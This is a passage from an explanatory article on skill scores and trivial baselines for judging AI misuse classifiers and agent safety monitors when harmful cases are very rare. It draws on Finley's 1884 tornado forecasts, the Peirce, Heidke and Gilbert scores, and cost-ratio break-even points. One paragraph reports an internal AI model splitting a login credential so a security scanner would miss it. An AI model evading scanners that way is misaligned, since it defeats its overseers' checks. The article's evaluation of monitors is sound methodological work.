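# Skill scores and trivial baselines for AI misuse classifiers and safety monitors at very low base rates

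## What is a skill score, and which trivial policies must a detector beat?

A skill score measures how much a set of forecasts improves on a reference that takes no skill to produce, such as the same forecast every day. Meteorologists developed the idea for rare weather. The same arithmetic applies to the software AI companies use to look for dangerous requests or misbehaving AI agents among very large numbers of harmless cases.

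The idea goes back to the tornado forecasts of John P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. In the spring of 1884 Finley studied the weather maps each morning and afternoon and declared conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the pooled results for March to May:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
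|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley graded himself by accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out correct, and scored (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. In some districts he claimed 100% for the whole period, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have scored 98.2%. A letter to *Science* that August had made much the same complaint, saying that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could do as well by predicting no tornadoes all season (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*).

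Someone who never forecast a tornado would have made 51 errors, one for each tornado. Finley made 95, because he missed 23 tornadoes and issued 72 false warnings. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, each correct warning removes one error and each false warning adds one. A forecaster therefore beats that policy on accuracy only if more than half of the warnings come true, and only 28 of Finley's 100 warnings did.

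Yet his warnings were informative. Ebert and Milne calculate that if he had issued his 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, fewer than two would have coincided with a tornado, so his 28 correct warnings were about 15 times the number expected by chance. Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce responded to Finley within months with measures that give credit for doing better than chance.

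### The two-by-two table

Finley never drew up the table above, but it is now the standard starting point for grading yes-or-no forecasts. CAWCR names the four boxes in its guide to forecast verification. A hit is a predicted event that occurred, and a miss is an event that occurred without a prediction. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not occur, and a correct negative is a case with neither a prediction nor an event. The other quantities are ratios of these counts.

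| Quantity | Definition | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | events / all cases | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Hit rate (H) | hits / events | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| False positive rate (F) | false alarms / non-events | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | hits / all warnings | 28 / 100 = 28% |
| Flag rate | all warnings / all cases | 100 / 2,803 = 3.6% |

Terms vary between fields, and some are easy to confuse. Meteorologists use "false alarm rate" for F and "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that fail, which is one minus precision. Finley's 72 false alarms give a false alarm rate of 2.6% and a false alarm ratio of 72%. Computer scientists usually call H "recall" or "true positive rate". Some authors use "hit rate" to mean plain accuracy.

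Two kinds of AI safeguard fit this table. The first, a misuse classifier, is a model that labels a user's request, or an AI system's answer, as harmful or harmless. Anthropic runs such classifiers on its Claude models. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer) in every exchange. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The written rules behind the first generation of these classifiers allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying technical paper, reports that combining the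 probe and the classifier strengthened the defence and reduced the compute it needed.

A safety monitor watches what an AI agent does, or how it reasons, while it works through a task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built after an internal model worked around its restrictions. In one case, the model split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Steps like these can look acceptable on their own, so the monitor reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Alerts can be very rare. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and none at the highest level.

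Both kinds of system commonly give each case a score, a number that is higher the more suspicious the case appears. (A skill score is different because it grades a whole record of decisions.) The system flags cases that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest. "Detector" will mean either kind of system once someone has set the threshold. Each case then falls into one of the four boxes, with "harmful" in place of "tornado" and "flagged" in place of "forecast". Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the hit rate and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. We therefore learn little about a detector from its hit rate without the matching false positive rate.

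### The general formula and its reference

Percentages such as Finley's 96.6% have no meaning until one knows what an unskilled forecaster would get. The skill score builds that comparison in. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general form:

skill score = (score − reference) / (perfect − reference)

Here "score" is the forecaster's result on some measure, "reference" is the result of the forecast it is compared against, and "perfect" is the result of a forecaster who knows every outcome in advance. The formula gives 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the reference, and a negative number for one who does worse. It works both for measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, and for error measures where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

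The measure and the reference are both free choices, and the second can reverse the verdict. With accuracy as the measure, Finley's record gives these results:

| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | Finley's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Never forecast a tornado | 98.2% | −0.86 |
| Forecast one at random, as often as Finley did | 94.7% | +0.36 |
| Always forecast a tornado | 1.8% | +0.97 |

The forecasts and the tornadoes are the same in all three rows. A claim that a system "has skill" is therefore incomplete until it names the reference, because almost any system will look skillful against a weak enough one.

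Meteorologists still run into this problem. The fractions skill score grades a rainfall forecast by comparing the fraction of each neighbourhood that was forecast to be wet with the fraction that was actually wet. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) gives an example of a forecast that passes the customary reference even though its correlation with the observed rain is substantially negative. The same forecast fails against a reference that the paper derives from random forecasting. The paper recommends using that reference, or comparing forecasts directly with simple baselines, instead of the customary one.

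Wheatcroft objects instead to the denominator. Perfection is usually out of reach for reasons that no forecaster controls, so a system described as "40% of the way to perfect" may already be as good as the available information allows. The ratio is also biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems are equally good by construction and are graded on N outcomes by mean squared error, the expected skill score of one against the other should be zero, but it is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.2 for 12 outcomes. He recommends reporting the plain difference, score minus reference. This dispute matters little for deciding whether a detector beats a trivial policy, because on any given record the skill score is positive exactly when the detector did better than the reference, whatever the denominator.

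### Four references that need no skill

Some rivals are available to anybody, without a model and without a look at the individual case.

The **never-flag policy** is to act on nothing, as if a company had not yet installed a detector. Its hit rate and false positive rate are both zero, and its accuracy is very high when the base rate is low.

The **always-flag policy** catches all misuse but also flags every legitimate use, so both rates are 1. A company adopts this policy whenever it withdraws a feature altogether or sends every action of an agent to a human reviewer.

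**Flagging at random at a fixed rate** means picking, say, 1% of cases by lottery. Harmful and harmless cases have the same chance of selection, so H and F both equal the chosen rate, and precision equals the base rate. A detector beats a lottery with the same number of flags whenever H is larger than F, a low standard that Finley easily met.

Never flagging and always flagging are lotteries with rates of 0% and 100%. The expected accuracy of any lottery in between is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the better of the two. The same holds for any measure that adds up a fixed penalty per miss and a fixed penalty per false alarm. A detector that beats both extremes therefore beats every lottery. Beating a lottery is not enough, because a detector can do that and still lose to one of the extremes, as Finley did.

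The **climatology forecast** gives probabilities instead of flags. It assigns every case the base rate, so every district has a 1.8% chance of a tornado every day. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, uses this forecast as the reference for its Brier skill score, which compares probability forecasts by their squared error. The climatology forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Turning the climatology forecast into decisions requires a threshold, and it then flags every case if the threshold is at or below the base rate and no cases if it is above.

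A "climatology" reference can be defined in more than one way. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that critics took the base rate from the period under test, when they should have taken it from earlier records. Murphy agrees that this understates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for noticing that the period was unusual. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026), which concerns an error measure for forecasts of quantities, distinguishes ordinary climatology from the constant forecast that does best under the error measure in use, and describes the second as the more natural benchmark. By the same reasoning, the reference that deserves attention for a detector is the best result one could get on the chosen measure without looking at the cases.

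### A detector at one harmful case in ten thousand

Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, so that π is 1 in 10,000. Its detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The numbers are invented. The detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
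| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

How likely is it that a flagged exchange is harmful? Bayes' rule gives the answer from the three rates alone. Exchanges that are harmful and flagged make up a share πH of all traffic. Those that are harmless and flagged make up (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

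precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) = 0.94%

About one flag in 106 is right, but this is not evidence that the detector is broken. A flag raises the chance that an exchange is harmful 94-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.94%. The detector's 10,094 flags include 95 harmful exchanges, while a random sample of the same size would include about one. Precision is low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than hits.

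Like Finley's forecasts, the detector is less accurate than a policy of never flagging anything. It is right in 95 + 989,901 cases, an accuracy of 99.00%. Without it, the company would be right in 999,900 cases, or 99.99%. The detector's skill score on accuracy is (95 − 9,999) / 100, or about −99, against the never-flag policy. It is +0.99 against the always-flag policy, which is right in 100 cases out of a million.

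Much of this is the work of the base rate, as one can see by holding H and F fixed and letting only π vary:

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 in 55 (Finley's tornadoes) | 64% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 99.00% | 99.90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 99.00% | 99.99% |

On a test set that is half harmful, the detector looks excellent in every column. It would also beat a policy of never flagging anything at the base rate of Finley's tornadoes. Its precision falls to 50% at a base rate of about 1 in 96, and below that rate never flagging is more accurate. To beat that policy at 1 in 10,000 without losing any hits, the company would have to bring the false positive rate below 0.0095%, or roughly one false alarm in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

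The comparison shows that 99% accuracy is no evidence in the detector's favour. It doesn't show that the company should switch the detector off, because accuracy gives a missed harmful exchange and a needless flag the same weight, and hardly anyone thinks they matter equally. Ebert and Milne make this point about avalanches and tornadoes, where a failure to warn is usually far more serious than a false alarm.

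### Ranking, probabilities and decisions

Asking whether a detector is good combines questions that need different evidence. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated the quality of forecasts (how well they match what happens) from their value (how much they benefit people who act on them). For detectors, it helps to divide quality once more.

A detector ranks cases well if harmful exchanges tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. The usual evidence for this is the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the company's software assigned a 95% probability of harm to each of its 10,094 flagged exchanges, its ranking would be no worse, even though fewer than 1% of those exchanges are harmful. CAWCR therefore treats the curve as a measure of potential usefulness.

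Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The software in the example would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0.94% for flagged exchanges and about 1 in 198,000 for the rest. But calibration is of little use without ranking. The climatology forecast is perfectly calibrated when the base rate is right, but it cannot rank exchanges because it gives them all the same probability.

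A high-quality detector does not necessarily lead to better decisions. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct and almost useless. Even a low probability can be useful, though. The American writer Nichols, whom Murphy quotes in his history of the Finley affair, argued in 1890 that the more important the event, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning. A 0.94% chance of harm may well justify a second look by a stronger classifier, but it would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

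## What do the standard skill scores show when the event is very rare?

Gilbert showed that accuracy favoured a forecaster who never warned, so he proposed a measure that did not. His measure and the ones that soon followed are still the standard scores for yes-or-no forecasts, though most are now named after people who rediscovered them.

### Gilbert, Peirce and Heidke

Gilbert began by dividing Finley's hits by the number of cases that had a tornado, a warning or both. This leaves out the 2,680 easy correct negatives, and Finley gets 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert rejected the ratio, now known as the threat score, because it depends on how common the event is. According to Murphy, he then estimated how many hits a forecaster would get by "random prognostication", which is the number of warnings times the number of events, divided by the number of cases. For Finley that is 1.8. Subtracting these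 chance hits gives the Gilbert score, or equitable threat score. With q for the flag rate, it is:

Gilbert = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits) = π(H − q) / (π(1 − H) + q(1 − π))

The reference is a lottery that issues as many warnings as the forecaster did. Finley scores 0.216.

Peirce used a thought experiment. Suppose an infallible forecaster handles a fraction i of all cases, and a guesser who issues warnings at some rate g handles the rest. Together they have a hit rate of i + (1 − i)g and a false positive rate of (1 − i)g. The difference between the two rates is i, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

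Peirce = hits / events − false alarms / non-events = H − F

Finley scores 0.523, as if an oracle had made about 52% of his forecasts and the rest had been random guesses. The formula no longer contains g, the rate at which the guesser predicts the event, so the reference is random guessing at any such rate.

The Heidke score corrects accuracy for chance. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle wrote it down in 1888, almost forty years before Heidke, and denied that it had any scientific value. In his view, removing chance from a figure like Finley's 96.6% "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Its formula is:

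Heidke = (correct − correct by chance) / (all cases − correct by chance) = 2π(H − q) / (π(1 − q) + q(1 − π))

The reference is again a lottery with the same number of warnings, and Finley scores 0.355. Outside meteorology the same quantity is Cohen's kappa.

Machine-learning researchers more often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 2πH / (π + q)

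F1 is not a skill score, since no reference policy appears in it. Finley's is 0.371.

### Why one detector scores both 0.94 and 0.018

The invented detector's 95 hits are 94 more than a lottery with the same 10,094 flags would get. Since the number of flags is the same, it also has 94 fewer false alarms, which makes 188 fewer errors in all. The chance-corrected scores start from this same achievement and divide it by different things:

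| Score | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 188 errors avoided | 200 errors that a perfect detector avoids, compared with a lottery of 100 flags | 0.94 |
| Heidke | 188 errors avoided | 10,192 errors made by a lottery of 10,094 flags | 0.018 |
| Gilbert | 94 hits beyond chance | 10,098 cases flagged, harmful or both, less one chance hit | 0.009 |
| F1 | 190 (twice the hits) | 10,194 (flags plus harmful cases) | 0.019 |
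| Accuracy skill against never flagging | 95 errors removed, 9,999 added | 100 errors made by never flagging | −99 |

The denominator of the Peirce score compares a perfect detector, which would raise only 100 flags, with one that raises 100 flags at random. The real detector's surplus of about 10,000 flags therefore doesn't affect that denominator. The surplus does affect the Heidke denominator, because the random detector used there raises as many flags as the real one.

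For the same table, the Peirce score of 0.94 means the detector separates harmful from harmless exchanges nearly as well as possible, while the Heidke score of 0.018 means its flags are nearly all wrong, although a few more are right than would be by chance. The German climatologist Köppen, whom Murphy also covers, concluded in 1893 that expressing the worth of a prediction as a single number was almost as impossible as doing so for the value of a person or a nation.

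### As the base rate approaches zero

Holding the hit rate at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%, one can see how much of each score comes from the base rate:

| Base rate | Peirce | Heidke | Gilbert | F1 | Accuracy skill against never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.086 | 0.16 | −9.0 |
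| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | −9,999 |

The choice of score matters little on a test set that is half harmful, but at low base rates it determines whether a classifier looks good or bad. The Peirce score stays the same because neither H nor F depends on π. Once π is far below F, nearly all flags are false alarms and the flag rate is close to F. The Heidke score is then roughly 2π(H − F)/F and F1 roughly 2πH/F, while the Gilbert score is about half the Heidke score. All three fall about tenfold when the base rate falls tenfold. To reach a Heidke score of 0.5 at 1 in 10,000 without losing hits, the company would have to cut its false alarms from 9,999 to about 185.

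In *The extreme dependency score*, a paper on weather forecasting, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) complained that the usual scores, including the Peirce score, shrink to zero for very rare events however good the forecasts are, which suggests that nobody can forecast such events with skill. Their result differs from the table because they assumed that forecasters keep the number of warnings in proportion to the number of events, and that the hit rate falls as events get rarer, as it typically does for operational weather forecasts. The hit rate and the false positive rate then both go to zero, and so does H − F. The invented detector doesn't fit these assumptions, because it raises 101 flags for every harmful exchange, and that ratio grows without limit as π falls.

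The model does apply to a company that tightens its threshold until the number of exchanges it flags equals the number that are harmful. If such a detector has a hit rate of 32% at a base rate of 1 in 100, 10% at 1 in 10,000 and 3.2% at 1 in a million, its Peirce score falls from 0.31 to 0.10 to 0.032. Yet at 1 in a million it still catches about 32,000 times as many harmful exchanges as flagging the same number at random would.

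Stephenson and colleagues wanted a score that reflects how slowly the hit rate decays. They modelled the hit rate as proportional to π raised to the power 1/η − 1, where η is 1 if the hit rate does not decay at all and ½ if it decays as fast as a lottery's. Their extreme dependency score is:

EDS = 2 log π / log(πH) − 1

As π goes to zero, the extreme dependency score tends to 2η − 1. For the detector with the tightened threshold, it is 0.6 at all three base rates. The paper tested the score on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, raising the rainfall threshold that defined the event. As the event became rarer, the Peirce and Gilbert scores of the UK Met Office's forecasts fell towards zero, but their extreme dependency score settled near 0.65. For a forecast that repeated the previous six hours' rainfall, it settled near 0.35.

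The formula does not count false alarms, which the paper acknowledges as a disadvantage. The invented detector scores 0.989, but flagging every exchange scores a perfect 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, flagging 1% of exchanges at random scores 0.33, because random flagging scores zero only when the flag rate equals the base rate. The paper recommends reporting the score with the ratio of warnings to events, which for the invented detector would be 0.989 and 101 flags per harmful exchange.

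### Equitability

A forecaster who knows the grading rule may be able to game it. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, shows how Finley could have done so. He could have withdrawn about half of his tornado warnings by coin toss, leaving 14 hits and 37 false alarms. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, even though a coin toss contains no information about the weather. His Peirce score would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.261.

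In 1992 the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy coined the term "equitable" for scores that rule out this kind of gain. An equitable score gives every constant or random forecast the same value, by convention zero. The Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores are equitable in large samples, but accuracy and F1 are not. Flagging everything has an F1 of 0.0002 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be excellent in the first setting but worse than flagging everything in the second.

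Equitability protects against hedging, but it also makes a score unable to settle whether a company should run the detector at all. Never flagging and always flagging both score zero. The first lets 100 harmful exchanges through, and the second stops 999,900 legitimate ones. A company can only regard those outcomes as equally bad if it thinks one missed harmful exchange is as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The Peirce score has exactly this exchange rate built in, as one can see by writing it as a list of deductions:

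Peirce = 1 − misses / harmful cases − false alarms / harmless cases

Each miss costs 1/100 of a point and each false alarm 1/999,900. If misses and false alarms count the same, never flagging wins by 9,904 errors, and the detector's score is 0.94 either way. (The ratio of 9,999 to 1 is also the point at which a detector's economic value peaks, and the peak equals the Peirce score.)

Switching to another equitable score from this group does not help, because the Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores are all positive exactly when H is larger than F. A positive value of any of them means only that the detector does better than flagging exchanges at random. A detector that caught 2 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raised 9,999 false alarms would have a positive score on all three.

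A small standard error does not change this. Stephenson gives the standard error of the Peirce score as the square root of H(1 − H)/(number of events) + F(1 − F)/(number of non-events). The invented detector's standard error is 0.022, so its score is more than 40 standard errors above zero. Finley's forecasts also score significantly above zero, but Stephenson says their skill did not necessarily make them valuable to anyone.

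### The case for using only the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne, two philosophers who write about avalanche forecasting, argue that Peirce's skill score is the only one in the literature that is adequate for events that are both rare and severe. They set three conditions.

A measure of skill must correct for the successes that guessing would produce. Accuracy does not do this, and neither does F1, so the F1 score that corresponds to guessing changes from one data set to the next.

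The term "direction of fit" comes from the philosophy of action, and Ebert and Milne explain it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket differs from the shopping list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it differs from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Forecasters are like the detective because they have to match their predictions to the world. A score should therefore hold the numbers of events and non-events fixed and measure the share of each that the forecaster got right, as Peirce's does. Precision holds the number of warnings fixed instead, and F1 mixes the two approaches. Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent. It defines a perfect forecaster as one who makes no errors, but its correction for chance assumes that this perfect forecaster issues as many warnings as the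 real one did. Both can be true only if the real forecaster's misses and false alarms happen to be equal in number.

**Weighting of errors.** A score for severe events should penalise misses more heavily than false alarms. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both have an accuracy of 98.8% and a Heidke score of 0.619. The Peirce score is 0.823 for the forecaster with one miss and 0.498 for the one with five.

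The choice of score affects which threshold is chosen. Ebert and Milne reanalyse a study of avalanche forecasts made by finding the most similar days in the historical record and predicting an avalanche if at least k of them had one. For the Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. For the Scottish data, the best values are 3 and 5 respectively. Maximising accuracy would have meant never forecasting an avalanche in Switzerland. For a misuse classifier, k corresponds to the threshold, and a company that maximised the Peirce score would likewise choose a lower threshold and flag more traffic than one that maximised the Heidke score.

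At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. A detector that catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms has a Peirce score of 0.94, the same as a rival that catches 94 and raises none. Ebert and Milne break ties by preferring the more accurate forecaster, which here is the rival. But if the first detector caught one more harmful exchange, its score would be 0.95 and it would rank above the rival, even though it would have only two more hits and 9,999 more false alarms. Some companies might want that trade, for instance if each hit stopped a serious attempt to build a weapon and each flag only led to a second look by another model, but few would want it if every flag closed an account.

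Stephenson had already identified the cause in 2000, when he described it as a weakness of the Peirce score that false alarms have almost no effect on it when correct negatives are very numerous. Cutting the invented detector's false alarms from 9,999 to 185 would raise its Heidke score from 0.018 to 0.5, but its Peirce score only from 0.94 to 0.95. Stephenson proposed the odds ratio, (hits × correct negatives) / (misses × false alarms), as an alternative. The same improvement would raise it from about 1,900 to about 100,000. But the odds ratio is also unaffected by the base rate when H and F are fixed, and Ebert and Milne object that the skill score he derives from it is perfect for a forecaster who makes only one kind of error.

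Ebert and Milne regard the heavy penalty on misses as desirable. They accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, but they treat how many false warnings are too many as a separate question, whose answer depends on the kind of event and how the public reacts. They also say that they are measuring the quality of forecasts, not their value to users. That is a fair defence, but it means that a company can't decide whether to switch its detector on from their conclusion alone, even if the conclusion is correct.

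A deeper problem with the third condition is that Ebert and Milne justify the weighting by the severity of the event, but the formula bases the weights on rarity alone. If misuse became a hundred times rarer, a miss would count as much as 999,999 false alarms instead of 9,999, although one missed exchange would do the same harm. Ebert and Milne concede that the weighting becomes a liability when an event is severe but common, which suggests that rarity was only a proxy for severity. A company that knows roughly how bad a miss is can put that figure into the calculation directly.

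Another objection is that the Peirce score requires the number of correct negatives, while F1 does not. The statistician Ian Jolliffe defended F1, under the name Dice coefficient, for cases where that number is unknown or hard to define. Ebert and Milne reply that such cases are rare for natural hazards. They may be more common for AI agents, because an agent's afternoon of work could be counted as one session or as several hundred actions. That choice affects the number of harmless cases and therefore the false positive rate.

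### Pooling coding traffic and biology traffic

The arguments so far assume that all exchanges come from one population. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how combining different populations can inflate a skill score. They imagine two islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so each island's forecaster can only draw a temperature at random from that island's usual range. The event is a temperature above zero, and one island is warmer than the other. Each forecaster has a skill of zero, but the skill calculated from both islands together is positive, and it grows as their climates diverge. This happens because the forecaster on the warm island predicts temperatures above zero more often, and they also occur more often there, which the pooled calculation counts as skill.

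Real forecasts show the same effect. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The Gilbert score was 0.415 when they put all locations into one table. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

In AI traffic, the base rate of harm also varies by subject. Suppose that 900,000 of the company's exchanges are about coding and 100,000 are about biology, and 10 of the coding exchanges and 90 of the biology exchanges are harmful. One candidate system flags every biology exchange and no coding exchanges. Another has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on both subjects.

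| | Hits | False alarms | Peirce, coding | Peirce, biology | Peirce, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all biology | 90 | 99,910 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Detector with H = 90%, F = 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The pooled tables are almost identical, so no score calculated from them can distinguish the two systems. Yet one system can't tell a student's question about cell cultures from a request for help with a pathogen. Its pooled score is accurate, because flagging biology does find more misuse than flagging at random. But it would be a mistake to credit a model with that improvement, because a rule that only checks the subject achieves it too.

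Pooling can also hide a failure. In a second experiment, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts worthless on one island, where the event was rare, and good on the other, where it was about ten times as common. The Gilbert score was about 0 on the first island and 0.53 on the second, and the pooled score was 0.50. Likewise, suppose a detector had a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on biology exchanges but never flagged a coding exchange. Its pooled Peirce score would be about 0.85, even though coding made up 90% of the traffic.

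Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the scores weighted by group size. For the detector that works only on biology, this average is 0.09. That seems too harsh, given that biology has 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so it is better to report the scores for both subjects. They acknowledge that splitting the data leaves fewer events in each group. With only 10 harmful coding exchanges, a hit rate of 90% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They also recommend running a forecast with no skill through the whole evaluation to check that it scores zero, which takes little effort. For a misuse classifier, the rule "flag all biology" would be a good candidate for that check.

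## When does a detector cost more than having no detector?

To decide whether a detector is worth running, a company can assign a cost to each kind of error, calculate the expected cost of each policy and choose the policy with the lowest. None of the scores so far lets the company specify how bad it considers a miss. Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, and in the Peirce score the base rate determines their relative weight.

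Let a false alarm cost one unit and a missed harmful case cost r units. The cost ratio r is then the number of false alarms that are together as bad as one miss. With π for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false positive rate, the expected costs are:

| Policy | Errors | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | Misses every harmful case | πr |
| Always flag | Raises a false alarm on every harmless case | 1 − π |
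| Detector | Misses a share 1 − H of harmful cases and flags a share F of harmless ones | π(1 − H)r + (1 − π)F |

This section treats hits and correct negatives as costing nothing. This assumption rules out little, because the choice between policies depends only on differences in cost, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) points out. The cost of a miss is how much more it costs to miss a harmful case than to catch it. If staff spend an hour on every flag, the company should include that hour in the cost of a false alarm and subtract it from the cost of a miss, because a miss spares them the work.

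### The two break-even points

The detector is cheaper than never flagging when

π(1 − H)r + (1 − π)F < πr

Subtracting π(1 − H)r from both sides gives

(1 − π)F < πHr

The left side is the cost of the false alarms, and the right side is the harm that the hits prevent. Dividing by πH gives the lower limit on the cost ratio:

**r > ((1 − π)/π) × (F/H)**

The detector is cheaper than always flagging when

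π(1 − H)r + (1 − π)F < 1 − π

Subtracting (1 − π)F from both sides gives

π(1 − H)r < (1 − π)(1 − F)

Now the left side is the cost of the misses, and the right side is the cost of the false alarms that the detector avoids by letting harmless cases through. Dividing by π(1 − H) gives the upper limit:

**r < ((1 − π)/π) × ((1 − F)/(1 − H))**

The invented detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. It is worth using only if a miss is between about 105 and about 198,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower limit is 9,999 × 0.01/0.95, which is also the number of false alarms per hit (9,999 false alarms for 95 hits). The upper limit is 9,999 × 0.99/0.05, which is also the number of correct negatives per miss.

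The total costs for a million exchanges, in units of one false alarm, are:

| Cost ratio | Never flag | Detector | Always flag | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,004 | 999,900 | Never flag |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,499 | 999,900 | Never flag |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,999 | 999,900 | Detector |
| 9,999 | 999,900 | 59,994 | 999,900 | Detector |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 509,999 | 999,900 | Detector |
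| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 5,009,999 | 999,900 | Always flag |

Comparing accuracy is the same as using a cost ratio of 1, which is why the detector did so badly on accuracy. At a cost ratio of a million, the detector's five misses count as worse than stopping every legitimate exchange. A company that thought a miss was that bad should withdraw the feature or have a person approve every exchange, instead of relying on this detector.

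### Why a hit rate above the false positive rate is not enough

If H is greater than F, then F/H is less than 1, so the lower limit is below (1 − π)/π. Since 1 − F is greater than 1 − H, the upper limit is above that value. The cost ratio (1 − π)/π therefore lies between the limits, and the detector beats both trivial policies at that ratio.

If H ≤ F, the lower limit is at least (1 − π)/π and the upper limit is at most (1 − π)/π, so no cost ratio satisfies both conditions. A detector is worth using at some cost ratio if and only if H > F.

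A positive Peirce, Heidke or Gilbert score doesn't show that a detector is worth running, because none of those scores depends on how many false alarms the company considers as bad as one miss. The detector with 2 hits and 9,999 false alarms, for example, is worth running only if that number is between about 5,000 and 10,100. A company that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms would do better with no detector.

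The upper limit divided by the lower limit is H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H)), which is Stephenson's odds ratio. It is about 1,900 for the invented detector and 2 for the one with two hits. The odds ratio does not depend on the base rate, so a change in the base rate multiplies both limits by the same factor. A detector with an excellent odds ratio can still be useless to a company whose cost ratio is outside the detector's range.

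The same limits settle the argument over Finley's tornado forecasts. The forecasts had 72 false warnings for 28 hits and 2,680 correct negatives for 23 misses, so they were better than always warning or never warning for anyone who thought a missed tornado was between 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false warning. Gilbert assumed the two errors were equally bad when he compared Finley with a forecaster who never warned.

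### How the limits move with the base rate

With the hit rate held at 95%, the detector pays for these cost ratios:

| Base rate | F = 10% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1,780 | 1.0 to 1,960 | 0.10 to 1,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 to 18,000 | 10.5 to 19,800 | 1.1 to 20,000 |
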